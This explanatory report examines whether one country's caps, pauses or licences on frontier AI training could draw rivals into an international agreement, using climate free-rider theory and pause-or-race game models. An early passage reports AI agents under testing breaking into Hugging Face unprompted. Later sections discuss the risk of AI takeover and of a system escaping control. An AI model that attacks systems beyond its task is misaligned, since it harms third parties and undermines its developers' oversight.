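# Can one country's limits on frontier AI training bring others into an international agreement?

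## What would a unilateral measure on frontier AI training be meant to achieve?

A unilateral measure on frontier AI training is a limit, pause or price that one country puts on training the most capable AI systems within its borders before other countries have agreed to do the same. The country that acts bears most of the burden, because its companies build new systems more slowly and its lead over rivals may shrink. All countries, including those that did nothing, share the benefit of a lower chance of a catastrophe that would cross borders. Much of the debate about such measures is therefore about what other countries would do next.

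Calls to pause or slow AI go back at least to 2023. They were taken more seriously in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to attack it. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to slow automated AI development. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the letter didn't specify how to do this. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for slowing frontier development without stopping it, whereas a pause stops it temporarily.

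### Frontier training and the computation behind it

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers. In training, computers process vast amounts of data and adjust those numbers until the model performs well. In deployment, the developer runs the finished model for users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most computation-intensive part of development. Engineers measure this computation by counting arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations).

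Frontier training means training models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. Capability is difficult to define in a statute, so laws and proposals usually use the amount of computation, or "compute", used in training. For example, a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI (2024) would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and also includes criteria for a model's size and expected abilities.

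The main reason to regulate compute rather than data or algorithms is that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues point out that a large training run is hard to miss, because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are also physical objects that a government can withhold, and their output is easy to measure and report. Very few firms can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, each of which travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German firm for its mirrors. These details come from Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by researchers who favour a global pause. They estimate that someone who wanted to go well past the current frontier in secret would need hundreds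 of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were serving customers.

Limiting compute is still an imperfect way to limit capability. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Developers have also shifted compute from pre-training, the first long pass over text, to post-training, the later refinement of the model. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026, while post-training goes from about 5% to 55%. If these estimates are roughly right, a cap that counted only pre-training would miss most of what the leading companies now do.

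Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, notes that those two countries build the world's most advanced systems. The United States has far more chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the compute of the top American laboratories at roughly 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the overall American advantage at about nine to one. On either figure, an American measure would cover most of the world's frontier training from the day it took effect, and China's response would matter most.

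### What a government could do

A cap on training compute forbids training runs above a certain size, or limits how much of its computing power a company may use to build better models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes the second kind. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would also have to publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be paying for work its competitors could use.

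If the share of compute for customers rises to 100%, the cap becomes a pause, because no compute remains for training. The AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap and admits that companies could stockpile training data beforehand and that their engineers would keep finding efficiencies. A March 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would instead stop the construction of data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, a critic of the bill, regards this as one version of a pause.

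A licence lets training go ahead once the developer has met safety conditions. PauseAI wants an agency to approve every run above a certain size. The AI Futures Project prefers a scheme in which independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's operations and the law sets a ceiling, for example a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. The project concedes that this is enormously high by the standards of aviation. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also prefers conditions to caps. In November 2026 he proposed that regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, though he gave no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

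A tax on training charges developers for the compute they use and lets them decide whether a run is worth the price. Unlike a cap, it raises revenue, but a rich enough company can still train whatever it likes.

Export controls are in a different category because they restrict other countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the sweeping American controls of October 2022 as part of a policy of slowing China's progress. In practice the categories overlap, since many who want the United States to slow itself also want it to hold China back. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports Chinese experts' view that the American camps for and against a slowdown both aim to contain China. The article ran in Global Times, a state-run paper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese decision-makers privately think.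 But it suggests that Beijing may not see a domestic limit as restraint if the limit comes with tighter chip controls.

### Three different aims

People who favour a national measure may want it to lower risk directly, to buy time, or to lead other countries to accept limits. These aims are easy to confuse, and a measure can achieve one without the others.

A unilateral measure can lower risk directly, without foreign cooperation, if the dangerous training happens at home. In an example from the AI Futures Project, which uses numbers only for illustration, a full-speed push to systems that outperform top human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. American regulation that still kept the country ahead of China could reduce that to around 40%, with no help from China. The remaining 40% is a strong reason to want other countries to show restraint too.

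One aim would be to delay dangerous capabilities so that other work can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He also thinks that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He argues that if the leader slows by more than its lead, the follower pulls ahead, which limits how long a delay can last.

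Getting other countries to accept limits is the aim that matters for an international agreement, and its success is the hardest to observe. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American work, an American slowdown would slow China too, as mtslive's *America First*, a commentary from the summer of 2026, suggests. That would help reduce risk and gain time. But China would not have accepted any limits, and it could speed up again if it found another way to make progress.

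If the United States and China adopted similar rules, that would not prove that one had led the other. Sheehan expects each government to act on safety for the sake of its own national security, "regardless of what the other does", and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. After their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed on an official AI dialogue. Sheehan wants it to spread knowledge and warns against using it to bargain. If he is right about the governments' motives, China might well regulate frontier training after the United States did, but for reasons that have little to do with the American example.

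There are several ways in which a first move might nonetheless bring others in:

- A rival that sees the leader limit itself has less reason to assume the worst about the leader's intentions.
- The leader's example may show that a country can restrain its laboratories without ruining its industry.
- A follower that races mainly because the leader does would lose that reason to race.
- Companies under a limit at home would want a level field, and so have a motive to press their government to get the same limit adopted abroad.
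- The first mover can use trade, as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would by banning exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws, according to a summary that a reader quotes under the essay *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*.
- Other governments can copy a rule that someone else has already tested, and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* imagines China adopting an American-style safety regime for open models or simply relying on the American one.

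And there are ways for it to fail:

- Other countries may free-ride, taking the extra safety and carrying on as before.
- The follower may overtake, and the country that acted first may then drop its limit in alarm.
- A country that has already stopped has given away a bargaining chip, because it can no longer offer to stop in exchange for something.

A country free-rides when it enjoys the safety that another country's restraint provides without bearing a share of the burden. A government can sincerely want less risk in the world and still free-ride, because leaving the restraint to others can be its best option.

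Leakage is the part of a measure's effect that is lost because the restricted activity moves abroad or grows there. If an American company shifts a training run to a data centre in a country without limits, the world is about as dangerous as before. The same is true if a foreign laboratory trains more because it has gained customers from restricted American competitors. Leakage is worse than free-riding because it cancels part of the first mover's effort rather than just failing to add to it.

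No world government can force states to keep their promises, so an international agreement must give its members a reason to stay. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. An agreement can meet both conditions and still be nearly useless if only a few countries have joined.

### Who wants a country to act alone?

Very few people want one country to stop frontier AI training altogether on its own. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of the confusion on this point. A supporter keeps proposing a verified pause by both the United States and China, and an opponent keeps replying that China would win if America paused alone. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter protests, and quotes leading advocates. They include PauseAI, which asks for a treaty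 that China also signs, and the activist David Krueger, who proposes a conditional pause by companies, then a conditional pause by the two governments, and then an international one.

The protest is mostly fair, but Alexander's supporter leaves out one exception. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI says individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", especially the United States. It adds that no one can expect countries to hold back for long while others continue, so it wants a global treaty. PauseAI would therefore welcome a short national pause as a first step.

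Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for an international ban, say they do not want one country to stop and fall behind. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they explain why they expect states to join. They argue that someone who imagines a country defecting is imagining a gamble with perhaps a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, which some governments might take. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with present methods means near-certain death for the builder too. A government that believed this would not be tempted to free-ride. Their argument depends on governments believing it, and for those that don't, they propose monitoring and, as a last resort, military force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence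 Research Institute, propose a similar agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training, with heavy emphasis on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

The case for acting alone comes mainly from people who want to slow AI down, and it grew stronger in the second half of 2026. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate by itself and probably keep its lead, in part because Chinese laboratories draw so much on American advances. mtslive makes a similar argument but calls it speculation. Parrack argues instead that the United States, with nine times China's compute, could devote twice as much of it as China does to AI research and still have plenty left for safety and security. Of these commentators, the AI Futures Project comes closest to treating a national measure as a step towards an agreement. It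 would start with domestic rules and extend them abroad as early as possible, tightening the American limit if China regulated and relaxing it if China sped up.

Opponents argue that any unilateral limit would hand the lead to China. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, predict that if the United States accepts limits, other nations will use the opening "to either catch up or potentially even race ahead". House Speaker Mike Johnson made much the same point about a moratorium in September 2026, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same fear among American laboratories and policymakers. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", but 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* disputes this remark. McBride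 and Thierer also object to a treaty, because they expect authoritarian states to cheat and doubt that any country would give inspectors the deep access to its models needed to check compliance.

Amodei's position is between the two camps. He wants American companies to slow down by less than their lead, but in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead allows for more than Amodei proposes, and asks him to answer Alexander's question of whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The question is useful to put to any critic because it distinguishes those who object only to going alone, whose objection a credible agreement would meet,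 from those who would refuse the agreement as well.

A similar test applies to those who say the United States must first get further ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She concludes from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. If so, no lead will ever be large enough for the United States to slow down, regardless of the estimates of Chinese progress.

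## Who gains and who pays when one country holds back?

Most of the people whom a limit on frontier training protects live abroad, so a government that cares only about its own citizens will ignore most of the limit's benefits. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mainly for cross-border pollution, and some of their results apply to AI.

Suppose a limit lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by Δp. The catastrophe would cost the country L, and the limit costs it C. The country gains from acting alone if

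Δp × L > C

and the world gains if

Δp × (the sum of every country's L) > C.

The second condition is easier to meet, so some limits are good for the world but bad for the country that adopts them.

For example, suppose that each of five equal countries would lose 20 units in a catastrophe, and that a country loses 3 units by limiting its own training. If the limit lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, it is worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit to that country and 5 to all five together. The country won't act, although the world would come out ahead by 2. If the limit lowers the risk by 20 points, it is worth 4 units to the country, more than the 3 it loses, so it acts. The other four then share a benefit of 16 without limiting their own training. A country will act alone only if its limit lowers the risk by more than 15 points, but the world gains from any reduction above 3 points.

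If all five countries adopt the 5-point limit and the reductions add up, each gains 5 and gives up 3, so each is better off by 2. But any one country could drop its limit, regain 3 and lose only 1. This holds whatever the other four do, so each has a reason to free-ride on an arrangement it prefers to having none.

In these conditions, Δp is the fall in risk after accounting for leakage. If half of the 20-point reduction disappears because training moves abroad, the limit is worth only 2 to the country, and the country no longer acts. The decision also depends on the government's own estimate of Δp. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, a fall from 75% to 40%, would justify any limit that made the United States lose less than about a third of what it would lose in an AI takeover. A government that puts the whole risk at 1% would expect to gain at most a hundredth of L, even from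 a perfect limit.

### Why large coalitions fall apart

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) was pessimistic about how much international agreements can achieve when no third party can enforce them. In the simplest version of his argument, a country either adopts a fixed limit or does nothing.

Each country chooses an amount of effort q, which for AI would be restraint. Each unit of effort by any country is worth b to every country. A country's own effort costs it cq²/2, so its marginal cost, cq, rises with each unit.

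A country outside the coalition increases its effort until its marginal cost, cq, equals its own marginal benefit, b, so it supplies b/c. In a coalition of k countries, each member counts the benefit to all k members, so it increases its effort until cq = kb and supplies kb/c.

Suppose one member leaves. Its own effort falls from kb/c to b/c. The remaining k − 1 members now have one country fewer to care about, so each of them cuts its effort by b/c. Total effort falls by 2(k − 1)b/c, half of it from the leaver and half from the others, and this costs the leaver 2(k − 1)b²/c. In return, the leaver saves (k² − 1)b²/2c on its own effort. Staying in pays only if the saving is no larger than the loss:

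(k² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(k − 1), or k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0.

The left side factors into (k − 1)(k − 3), so the condition fails for any k above 3. At most three countries can sustain an agreement, and with exactly three, each is indifferent between staying and leaving.

The condition no longer depends on b or c. Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of the theory, that a larger b raises the cost and the benefit of taking part in the same proportion. In this model, then, a greater danger from AI makes members do more but does not enlarge the coalition, so one cannot argue that every country will join because AI is so dangerous.

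With ten countries, and b and c both set to 1, the outcomes are:

| Arrangement | Total effort | Net gain per member | Net gain per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Three cooperate | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| Nine cooperate, one leaves | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| All ten cooperate | 100 | 50 | – |

If all countries cooperated, they would produce 100 units of effort. But a country that leaves this full coalition raises its own gain from 50 to 81.5, so the coalition does not last. The stable coalition produces 16 units, and countries outside it still do better than its members.

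The model's result for unilateral measures is discouraging. An outsider supplies b/c whatever the others do, so if one country does far more than its own interest requires, the others neither follow nor slacken. They do slacken if each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) works out that case for a single government that cares about the whole world while all the others care only about themselves. That government adopts a stricter policy than it would need if everyone cooperated, because it tries to make up for some of what the others leave undone. Harstad also cites a result by Schopf that this kind of altruism can shrink the coalition, because free-riders take advantage of it.

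Differences in size make a coalition harder to form. Schmidt and colleagues show that when countries differ only in population, at most two of them form a coalition, and the smaller must be at least half the size of the larger. A small country that joins a much bigger one must match its partner's per-person effort, and the partner does only slightly more in return.

Real agreements are often much bigger than this. As Harstad recounts, 37 countries committed to cutting emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 (Canada later withdrew), and nearly every country belongs to the Paris Agreement of 2015. One reason is that more countries join agreements that require little of them.

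Another possible reason is the length of the agreement. If an expected member stays away, the others may sign only a short agreement and wait for that country to come back. But countries invest less in clean technology when new talks are near, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply and will face demands to cut more. The absent country therefore loses some of the investment the others would have made. Harstad shows that, for some values of the costs, this prospect can hold together a coalition of many more than three countries. For AI, the equivalent investment might be in safety research or technology for checking compliance, though this parallel is speculative.

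The figure of three depends on the model and the problem. Using a different model, Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others.

### Where frontier AI departs from the model

The most helpful difference is that an agreement needs few countries. If only the United States and China train frontier models, a coalition of the two includes every country with frontier training to limit. In the model above, two countries produce 2 units of effort separately and 4 together, which is full cooperation. Either would lose by leaving, since its net gain would fall from 2 to 1.5. The rest of the world benefits from the added safety without contributing, but that does no harm as long as those countries don't start frontier training or host it for others. This advantage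 may not last, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would let more countries train frontier models. With ten such countries, the figures in the table would apply again.

The two countries are also unequal, but which one is bigger depends on the measure. In Schmidt and colleagues' model, a bigger country has both more people to protect and more capacity to make cuts. China has about four times the American population but, on Parrack's figures, only a ninth of the computing power. We therefore can't use the rule about half the size to predict which of the two would stay out, or whether either would.

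A second difference is that the country that acts may itself be a main victim. An accident during training could do its first damage there, or a catastrophe could kill everyone. If L rises from 20 to 200 in the five-country example, the 5-point fall in risk is worth 10 to the country that acts, well above the cost of 3, so free-riding is no longer an obstacle to acting alone. This may not help to bring in others, because if they can see that a country would limit itself anyway, they have no need to offer anything in exchange.

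Barrett's model also assumes that countries' efforts add up, but with AI, one reckless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose two countries each run a programme with an independent 50% chance of disaster, so the combined chance is 75%. If one stops, the chance falls by 25 percentage points, to 50%. If the other stops too, it falls by another 50 points, to zero. The first country therefore has less to gain from stopping, but its restraint makes the second country's more valuable, which improves the prospect of a response.

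Relative power works against a first move. In the climate model, a country that cuts its emissions loses the cost of the cuts and nothing else. A country that slows its AI development may also lose military or economic ground to a rival. Call that loss R, and the condition for acting alone becomes

Δp × L > C + R.

In the five-country example, the 20-point limit brought the country a gain of 4 and a loss of 3, so the country adopted it. If the country also loses 2 by falling behind its rivals (R), its total loss is 5 and it no longer adopts the limit. R may cancel out for the world as a whole, because the rivals gain roughly what the country loses. R therefore widens the gap between what is good for one country and what is good for everyone. It also gives outsiders more reason to stay out, since they gain ground as well as safety.

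R shrinks if both countries slow down together, so concern about relative power is a stronger argument against acting alone than against a joint agreement. Amodei proposes slowing by less than the lead to keep R small without an agreement. The follower may still object that slowing together keeps it in second place. If the follower learns a great deal from the leader's work, the leader's limit also slows the follower, which reduces R and shifts some of the loss abroad.

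These differences probably make an agreement between two countries easier to sustain than a global climate treaty. But they don't make one country's restraint much more likely to bring one about, because the first mover's extra worry, R, goes away only once the other side has also slowed down. How a rival would respond depends on its motives as well as on what it stands to lose.

### Do governments actually free-ride?

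Weak climate policies could result from free-riding, lobbying or indifferent voters. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern that free-riding should produce but other explanations wouldn't.

One test of free-riding uses carbon prices, meaning what emitters pay in taxes or permits for each tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that counts only the damage to its own people would set a price in proportion to its population, because a large country suffers more of the damage from its own emissions. A government that cares about the whole world would set the same price whatever its country's size. If free-riding dominates, the American price should be about 2.6 times the Japanese price and 33 times the Swedish price. In 2020 the average prices, weighted by emissions, were about $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden.

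A pattern across three countries could be a coincidence, so the researchers compared 195, mostly with data for 2020, and counted a missing carbon price as zero. If countries were free-riding, those with more people should have had higher prices. Instead, each extra percentage point of world population was associated with a price about 22 cents lower, though the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.49). The researchers found no positive effect when they left out China and India, or looked only at Europe, or only at countries that had a carbon price. They also found none after controlling for national income, dependence on fossil fuels, quality of government and expected climate damage per person, among other things.

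The test has weaknesses. Carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy, so a country that relies on subsidies and emission standards appears to be doing little in these data. Members of the European Union set part of their carbon price jointly, so Sweden is not quite a country of ten million people acting alone. But the theory predicts a very large effect, and the American and Swedish prices differ by a factor of about 90 in the opposite direction. That makes it hard to conclude that narrow national interest is the main thing that determines carbon prices.

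Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reached a similar conclusion from statistics, archives and interviews with political elites. They argue that climate policy is mostly a matter of distributive conflict, meaning fights within each country over who gains and who loses. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would make their own efforts depend on those of others and would do little until a treaty restrained free-riders. They did not find good evidence of either behavior.

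Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that standard models of free-riding don't imply either of these things. The derivation above supports them, since every outsider in it supplies b/c without a treaty, whatever the others do. A government can therefore have its own climate policy, ignore everyone else's, and still be free-riding in the sense that it does less than the world needs. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) responded in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* and, judging by the title, kept their position.

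Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, and their point limits what Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence can rule out. It weakens the country-size test less, because Schmidt and colleagues derive their prediction from a standard model. The two accounts can also both be true, since a government under pressure from its coal industry may also be happy to let other countries cut emissions.

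Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, studied whether countries do less when others do more. Across 199 countries and the European Union between 1990 and 2024, a country tended to pass more climate laws after a year in which the others had passed more. This held after he allowed for each country's own upward trend. He also found that other countries did not compensate when Donald Trump won the American presidency in 2016, and the number of new laws hardly changed. After Joe Biden won in 2020, the chance that a country would adopt a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points.

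Melnick describes the year-by-year correlations as suggestive rather than causal. The 2020 result is also uncertain, because the estimate uses about four years of data on either side of the election, and many other events in that time, including a pandemic, could have affected it.

His explanation is that governments learn from one another. When a country spends heavily on clean energy, it shows that it expects the investment to pay off, which encourages others to invest. In his model, this encouragement is stronger than the temptation to free-ride when the follower's optimism about the returns outweighs its aversion to the risk.

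### What the two accounts imply for AI

If governments mostly free-ride, an American limit on frontier training would make the world safer but give China no reason to adopt its own. Supporters of an agreement would then do better to focus on a deal between the two countries with the most to lose, and on penalties, such as trade restrictions, for countries that stay out.

If distributive conflict matters more, the main obstacles are inside each country. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020) presents climate politics as a contest between the owners of assets that cause warming, such as fossil fuel plants, and the owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. A similar contest over AI would set developers, chip makers and data centre investors against the banks, hospitals and other businesses that a serious AI accident would hurt. The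 first group is small and knows exactly what a limit would cost it. The second is much larger, but most of its members don't yet think they have a stake.

On this account, a first move could influence other countries even without changing their strategic position. If American companies stayed profitable under a limit, Chinese officials who wanted one could cite those profits when their own industry objected. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that border adjustments may work better than sanctions if governments mainly fear for the competitiveness of their industries, and that information campaigns may work better than either if the obstacle is public opposition.

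Melnick's account depends on what other countries would learn from the first country's limit. An American limit might persuade Chinese leaders that the danger is real, since the companies closest to the technology would have accepted a sacrifice to avoid it. But copying a training limit requires a country to give something up, unlike copying a successful energy policy, which it would expect to profit from.

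Relative power is also the reason to be careful about applying any of the climate evidence to AI. Sweden's carbon price gave no rival a military advantage, so Swedish politicians could debate its effects on jobs and fuel bills without considering who would overtake Sweden. American politicians who oppose a limit on AI ask which country would overtake the United States.

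## Would a rival answer restraint with restraint?

A government that sees the leading country pause can pause too or keep going and try to win. Its choice depends on how much it values winning and how dangerous it thinks its own programme is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, quantifies this choice in a game between two countries, each of which either pauses frontier training or races.

In the game, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control, the dominant position that the most capable AI would bring, is worth a further 4. Countries that make the same choice share control equally, while a country that races alone gets all of it. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out everything both countries value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. A country's payoff is its chance of surviving times what it would then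 have, minus its costs:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Race alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Pause alone: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan presents these as illustrations and says there is no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. The result depends on the ranking of the four payoffs, and fairly small changes in the risks can alter it.

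### Four versions of one game

Suppose the leader pauses and the follower can see it. The follower gets a payoff of 2.5 if it also pauses and 3.2 if it races, so it races. The leader then gets 0.6 and would get 1.0 by resuming. If the leader had raced from the start, the follower would have raced too, since 1.0 beats 0.6. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 by pausing. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, the follower does not respond to a pause by pausing, however visible and sincere the leader's pause is. The follower would have less to gain from racing if the leader could catch it in time and resume, but that depends on monitoring.

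Gan analyzes only the prisoner's dilemma, but the same formulas apply at other levels of risk. Suppose both governments believe that a single racing country creates a 36% chance of catastrophe instead of 20%. Racing alone is then worth 0.64 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 from pausing together, so a follower that sees the leader pause will pause too. The same is true whenever the risk is above 34%.

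The value of pausing alone also falls, from 0.6 to 0.44, so each country still races if it expects the other to. This is an assurance game, in which each country wants to cooperate only if the other does. Two outcomes are stable, one where both pause and one where both race. If the countries chose at the same time, each would need to be about 85% sure that the other would pause before doing so itself. If one visibly pauses first, the other no longer has that doubt.

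The leader still takes a chance, because it may have misjudged how much the follower fears a race. If the leader pauses, its payoff is 2.5 if the follower pauses too and 0.44 if it doesn't. If the leader doesn't pause, both race and its payoff is 1.0. With these payoffs, pausing first is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the follower will do the same. The 0.44 assumes that the leader stays paused to the end, so it would lose less from a failed attempt if it could resume before the follower caught up.

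The follower switches because the higher risk changes what it gains and loses by racing after the leader has paused. Racing would gain it the other half of strategic control, worth 2 if the world survives, but would put the 3 units it already has at greater risk and require spending 0.6 more. When a lone race carries a 20% risk, the gain is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the loss is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the follower races. At 36%, the gain falls to 1.28 and the loss rises to 1.38, so it pauses too. Within this game, then, pausing first works when the rival expects to lose more than it gains by racing alone. Lowering the value of winning has the same effect as raising the risk, and with the original risks, the follower would match a pause if control were worth less than 2 instead of 4.

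Greater fear of a race between both countries, by contrast, can lead each to pause independently. If the 36% stays the same but the risk when both race rises from 40% to 60%, racing together is worth 0.4, less than the 0.44 from pausing alone. Pausing is then best whatever the other country does, so both would pause, but neither would be responding to the other's restraint.

If the risk from a joint race rises to 60% while the risk from a lone race stays at 20%, the leader would rather stay paused than join a race (a payoff of 0.6 versus 0.4), and the follower would rather race against a paused leader than pause too (3.2 versus 2.5). Game theorists call this chicken. If the follower knows that the leader fears a joint race, the leader can't credibly threaten to resume, so the follower can race while the leader stays paused.

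| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race | Race |
| 36% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.44 | Pause | Race |
| 36% | 60% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | Pause | Pause |
| 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Race | Pause |

Pausing together has a payoff of 2.5 for each country in every row, but one country's first move turns a likely race into a joint pause only in the second row. The risks in the table are the ones governments perceive, as Gan points out, so new evidence about the danger could move two countries to a different row without any change in the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a government that understood the danger would not be tempted to defect, so they are in effect hoping for the third row.

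### When one country is far ahead

The table treats the two countries as equals, but a leader has less need to race than a follower does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, build this difference into a game about superintelligence. They use four variables:

- the capability gap between the two countries;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
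- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, which makes the better-placed country less sure of winning.

If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control, with ruinous results for everyone. A pausing country takes no such risk but develops more slowly. It can still win, so "pause" here is closer to careful development than to a complete stop.

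The researchers find four possible "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony both countries pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each country will pause if it expects the other to, as in the assurance game. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races.

Their formulas show how Subversion arises. In a winner-takes-all example with low technological uncertainty, the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both countries race or both pause. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. The follower will race unless it thinks losing control would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The leader has much less to gain from racing, so it pauses, even if the follower races, once it thinks losing control would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. If both countries' estimates of how bad losing control would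 be fall between those two values, the leader pauses and the follower races.

At parity, the follower's threshold is only 1.6. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader readier to pause and the follower less ready to match it. On this model, the larger lead that some in Washington want before the United States slows down would make an American pause safer for America but less likely to bring China along. Other changes would make the follower readier to match a pause. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower's threshold drops from 3.7 to 2.3. Doubling technological uncertainty lowers it to 1.6 if the capability gap stays the same.

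Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks the next month, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

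This evidence shows that concern spread quickly in 2023, especially in the United States and Britain. It is little help in judging whether concern has grown since, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. More importantly, none of it measures what Chinese leaders believe, and their beliefs would determine whether China matched a pause. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration, but signing a statement of concern requires much less of a country than giving up a chance to win. Two of the seven researchers are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and ran some of the polling they cite.

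### Why others may do less

So far each country has had only two choices. If countries can instead choose how much to restrain themselves, some may do less when another does more. The economist Michael Hoel analysed this problem in 1991 for countries that share pollution. He found that when one country cuts its emissions unilaterally, others may raise theirs, and that a unilateral cut before negotiations can also lead to a weaker agreement.

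A simple example shows both effects. Let two countries supply efforts q₁ and q₂, with total Q. Each gets a benefit of 12Q − Q²/2, so every extra unit of effort is worth less than the one before, and each pays q²/2 for its own effort. The second country increases its effort until the marginal benefit, 12 − Q, equals its marginal cost, q₂. This gives

q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2.

If both act this way, each supplies 4 units of effort and gains 56. If the first country instead commits to 6, the second cuts its effort to 3, so the first country's two extra units add only one to the total. The first country's gain falls to 49.5, and the second's rises to 63.

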